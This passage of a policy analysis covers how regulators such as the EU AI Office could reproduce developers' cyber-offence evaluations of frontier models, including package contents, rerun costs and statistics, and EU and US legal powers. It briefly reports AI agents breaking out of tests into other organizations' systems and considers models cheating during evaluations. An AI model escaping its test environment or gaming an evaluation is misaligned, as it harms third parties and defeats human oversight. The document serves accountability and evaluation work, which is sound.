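| Evaluation code | The harness, scorer and analysis scripts, with stored copies of the software libraries they use |
| Documentation | The claim, the 30% threshold, the plan written before the test, and a list of excluded runs with reasons |
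| Evaluation environment | Disk images of the target machines, the network rules, and the date to set on the machines' clocks |
| Computing environment | The model version and its hash, number format, serving software, chips, sampling settings, and which filters were on |
| Elicitation techniques | Final prompts and tools, the rule for summarizing long histories, how the developer trained away refusals, and a log of what the team tried |

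Some of these details are easy to forget. The clock matters because security certificates expire, and a challenge that worked in March may fail a year later for that reason alone. Stored copies of the libraries matter because a harness that downloads them again may get newer versions that behave differently. If a target machine runs commercial software, the developer may not be licensed to copy it, even for a regulator.

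The working solutions are the most dangerous part of the package, but also one of the most useful, because the AI Office can use them to test its own copy of each challenge before paying to run a model. If a solution no longer retrieves the flag, the Office's copy is broken.

The developer should also include a full set of results for an open-weight model on the same challenges, which the Code doesn't list, so that the AI Office can check its installation without access to the closed model.

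### Whether the AI Office could rerun it

The AI Office could use the package alone to rescore the transcripts, redo the analysis and test the open-weight model. It could not check the 22% figure, because the public API serves only the released version of the model.

If the Office also got the version without refusals, the computing cost would be modest. The 600 runs would use at most 3 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million, that is $15,000. Running a random 50 of the challenges would cost a quarter as much, but the result would be less precise. Suppose the luck of a single run has an average variance of 0.08. If the Office and the developer each have three runs on the same 50 challenges, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

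√(2 × 0.08 / 150) ≈ 3.3 points

The model's score was 8 points below the threshold. If the Office's set-up really produced scores 8 points higher, the smaller rerun would have only about a two-in-three chance of showing a significant difference. With all 200 challenges, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points and the Office would almost certainly detect the difference. For a decision this important, the extra $11,000 is well worth paying.

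Having somewhere safe to run the test is the harder part. In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, said that the European Commission was building secure test environments so that it could examine the most advanced models itself. The Commission did not specify which models it would test there.

### What companies have to provide anyway

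Releasing such a package is optional, but other parts of the Code commit every signatory of the safety chapter to provide certain information. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. The AI Act applies whether or not a company has signed the Code.

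| Route | What the AI Office can get | When | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure release | Evaluation materials | When the company chooses | Nobody |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Results, descriptions of methods, and samples of inputs and outputs | Normally by the model's release | Signatories |
| Further documentation (Measure 10.1) | A detailed description of the evaluations, with results and strategies | On request | Signatories |
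| Information request (Article 91) | Documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance | By the deadline in the request | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| Commission evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model | By the deadline in the request | Any provider of a general-purpose model |

A company sends its Model Report to the AI Office without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The report has to contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Small companies may give less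 detail.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to reliably find an occasional problem. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would have a 41% chance of including an example. If it cheated in 2%, the chance would be under 10%, and the Office would need about 150 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code lets the Office get a "sufficiently large number" of further samples if it requests them.

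**Documentation on request.** Measure 10.1 commits signatories to keep their documentation for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market. It covers a detailed description of the evaluations but doesn't mention code, disk images or the model itself. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to rerun its own test by the fifth year. Storing a harness and 200 challenges costs very little, and the AI Office could reasonably ask companies to do it.

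Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage leads to less checking rather than a later release.

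When external evaluators take part, the Model Report includes any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. It also describes what access they had, unless they tell the AI Office directly. The Office can therefore compare their access with that of the company's own team, which the public usually can't do. The Office has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks for experts' views on evaluators who work inside companies.

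### Information requests and the Commission's own tests

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that don't depend on the Code. The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes its power to request a company's documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance, which probably includes transcripts and evaluation code. A request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

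Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the European AI Board. It may do so either to assess compliance if the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the Office can test for systemic risks without sending an information request first.

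The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. The access that the Commission can demand includes:

- an API, or internal access to the model
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can extend to everything the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a company can't meet the requirement with a connection too slow for a long agent test. In the hacking example, these rules would let the Office demand the version without refusals and run all 600 attempts.

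The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging, as far as that is necessary to protect the evaluation. This stops the developer from seeing secret test questions, but the Commission would then hold the only transcripts. If it lost them or recorded them badly, nobody could check the result of the evaluation.

A company may well want to check the Commission's results. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. Three weeks is enough to rerun 600 hacking attempts but far too short for a new trial with human participants, although the company can ask for more time. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the documents in the Commission's file. But the regulation excludes the Commission's internal documents from this access and doesn't say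 whether transcripts from the Commission's tests count as internal. They shouldn't, because a company can't properly dispute a score without them.

The time limit for imposing fines is five years from the conduct in question. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to ten years in total, or longer if a court case suspends it. A dispute could therefore concern a model that the developer withdrew years earlier. The ten-year rule on documentation would help, but rerunning an evaluation would also require a working copy of the model.

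#### Choosing experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. To judge an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

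This rule doesn't automatically exclude anyone, but it can make experienced evaluators harder to appoint. METR and Apollo Research, which are among the most experienced, both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The Commission would have to weigh those agreements even if it wanted the two organizations to test another company's model. The Commission's earlier appointments count too, so it can't simply rely on the same few experts every time. Academics without industry contracts would pass more easily, but fewer of them have run large agent tests.

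Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. A company can object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026, and by the end of the month the office had sent its first formal information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another covered copyright and training data. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, but the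 Commission did not name them.

The EU AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke out of tests and into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office considered the documents insufficient that the two companies had voluntarily disclosed. If the report is correct, voluntary sharing fell short in one of its first serious trials.

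On 6 November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Companies can only answer an information request with what they have noticed or recorded.

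The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

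These published accounts describe questions about incidents, monitoring and outside testing. They don't mention any demand for evaluation code or a full set of transcripts, so it is still unclear whether the Commission is willing to check a developer's score.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act contains exemptions for research. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The answer matters most for models that a company uses internally and never sells, because the Code ties the Model Report to when a model goes on the market.

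Formal powers also don't guarantee quick access. As of May 2026, before the powers applied, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting to test it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that US export control orders then contributed to a months-long delay, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. A European fine would not help much if an American company needed US government permission to comply.

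### American laws and voluntary agreements

New York came closer than the EU to making reproducibility a legal duty. The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Unlike the Code, this rule set a standard that an outsider could check, and a developer that didn't record its token limit would have broken it.

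New York amended the Act in March 2026, before it took effect, and brought it much closer to California's law. California has no equivalent of the replication rule, so the amendment may have removed that rule. Many descriptions of the Act predate the change, so developers and researchers would need to check the amended statute to find out.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly about transparency. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible and keep the unredacted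 text for five years.

A summary contains much less than a package. In the hacking example, the developer could report that its model scored 22%, below its threshold, and that no outsider took part. The state would learn almost nothing about whether the score was right, although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The wording of each law therefore matters more than whether it mentions testing. Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act raise the same questions as the laws above: whether the developer must keep the evaluation materials or only a description of them, who can demand them and for how long, and whether anyone has the power to rerun the test.

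CAISI and UK AISI can run such tests, but they are not regulators. They work with developers through voluntary agreements and can't fine a company that declines to cooperate. Even so, they have often had better access than authorities that can impose fines. UK AISI had already tested Mythos by May, when the Commission was still in talks about it, and CAISI has examined unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

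Companies may share more with an institute because it can't punish them for what it finds. An institute can also start work before release, while a regulator may get involved only after something has gone wrong. But a company can end or narrow the arrangement when a result is likely to be unwelcome. A regulator that can compel access gives companies a reason to keep cooperating with the institutes, since they may otherwise face a formal request.

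### Objections to giving regulators more

Evaluation materials shared with regulators could leak. A full package for a hacking test would put 200 working exploits and a method for removing refusals in one place. In May, journalists asked the Commission how it would secure access to powerful models, and its spokesperson gave no specifics. The confidentiality rules in the implementing regulation help, but they don't stop hackers from stealing the materials.

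The developer could keep the package on its own servers and give the AI Office only a hash of it at release. If a dispute arose, the Office could inspect the package there and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. But a hash can't show that the package is complete, so the Office would need to open a few packages at random while the original team can still supply anything missing.

Concerns about trade secrets are a weaker objection to sharing evaluation materials with regulators than with outside evaluators who work with several developers, because a regulator doesn't compete with the companies it supervises. EU rules let the European Commission require companies to justify each claim of secrecy. If a company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

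Confidentiality protections have one gap. When the Commission opens a case against a company, that company's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, including any documents from a rival. They must not share what they see, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with a competitor in the next three years. The Commission can also withhold a document in exceptional cases. Elicitation methods deserve that protection because an expert can't forget a useful technique after learning it.

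The AI Office has too few technical staff. It employs around 125 people, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, says is nowhere near enough. Only some of them could rebuild a hacking test. If the Office collected packages that nobody opened, companies could cite the release as evidence of reproducibility even though nobody had checked them.

Checking these materials doesn't require a large staff. If reading a transcript takes half an hour, one person could read all 600 in about eight weeks, or a random sample of 50 in 25 hours. If 5% of the runs had a particular problem, that sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one example. Rescoring takes even less staff time because it is mostly automated. The Office needs a few very good engineers more than hundreds of new lawyers, and it can hire outside experts for the rest.

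The hardest objection to answer is that a rerun with the developer's own materials could repeat the developer's mistakes and give a wrong score official backing. If 20 of the 200 challenges were impossible because of a fault in the target machines, the Office would get 22% again, although the model solved about 24% of the challenges that worked.

Running the working solutions would expose that fault, but it wouldn't reveal a harness that loses important information halfway through a task. To find that, the Office could run 50 of the challenges in its own harness and then with the developer's package. If the model scored 35% in the Office's harness and 22% in the developer's, the developer's result would be reproducible, but the model would still need the safeguards.
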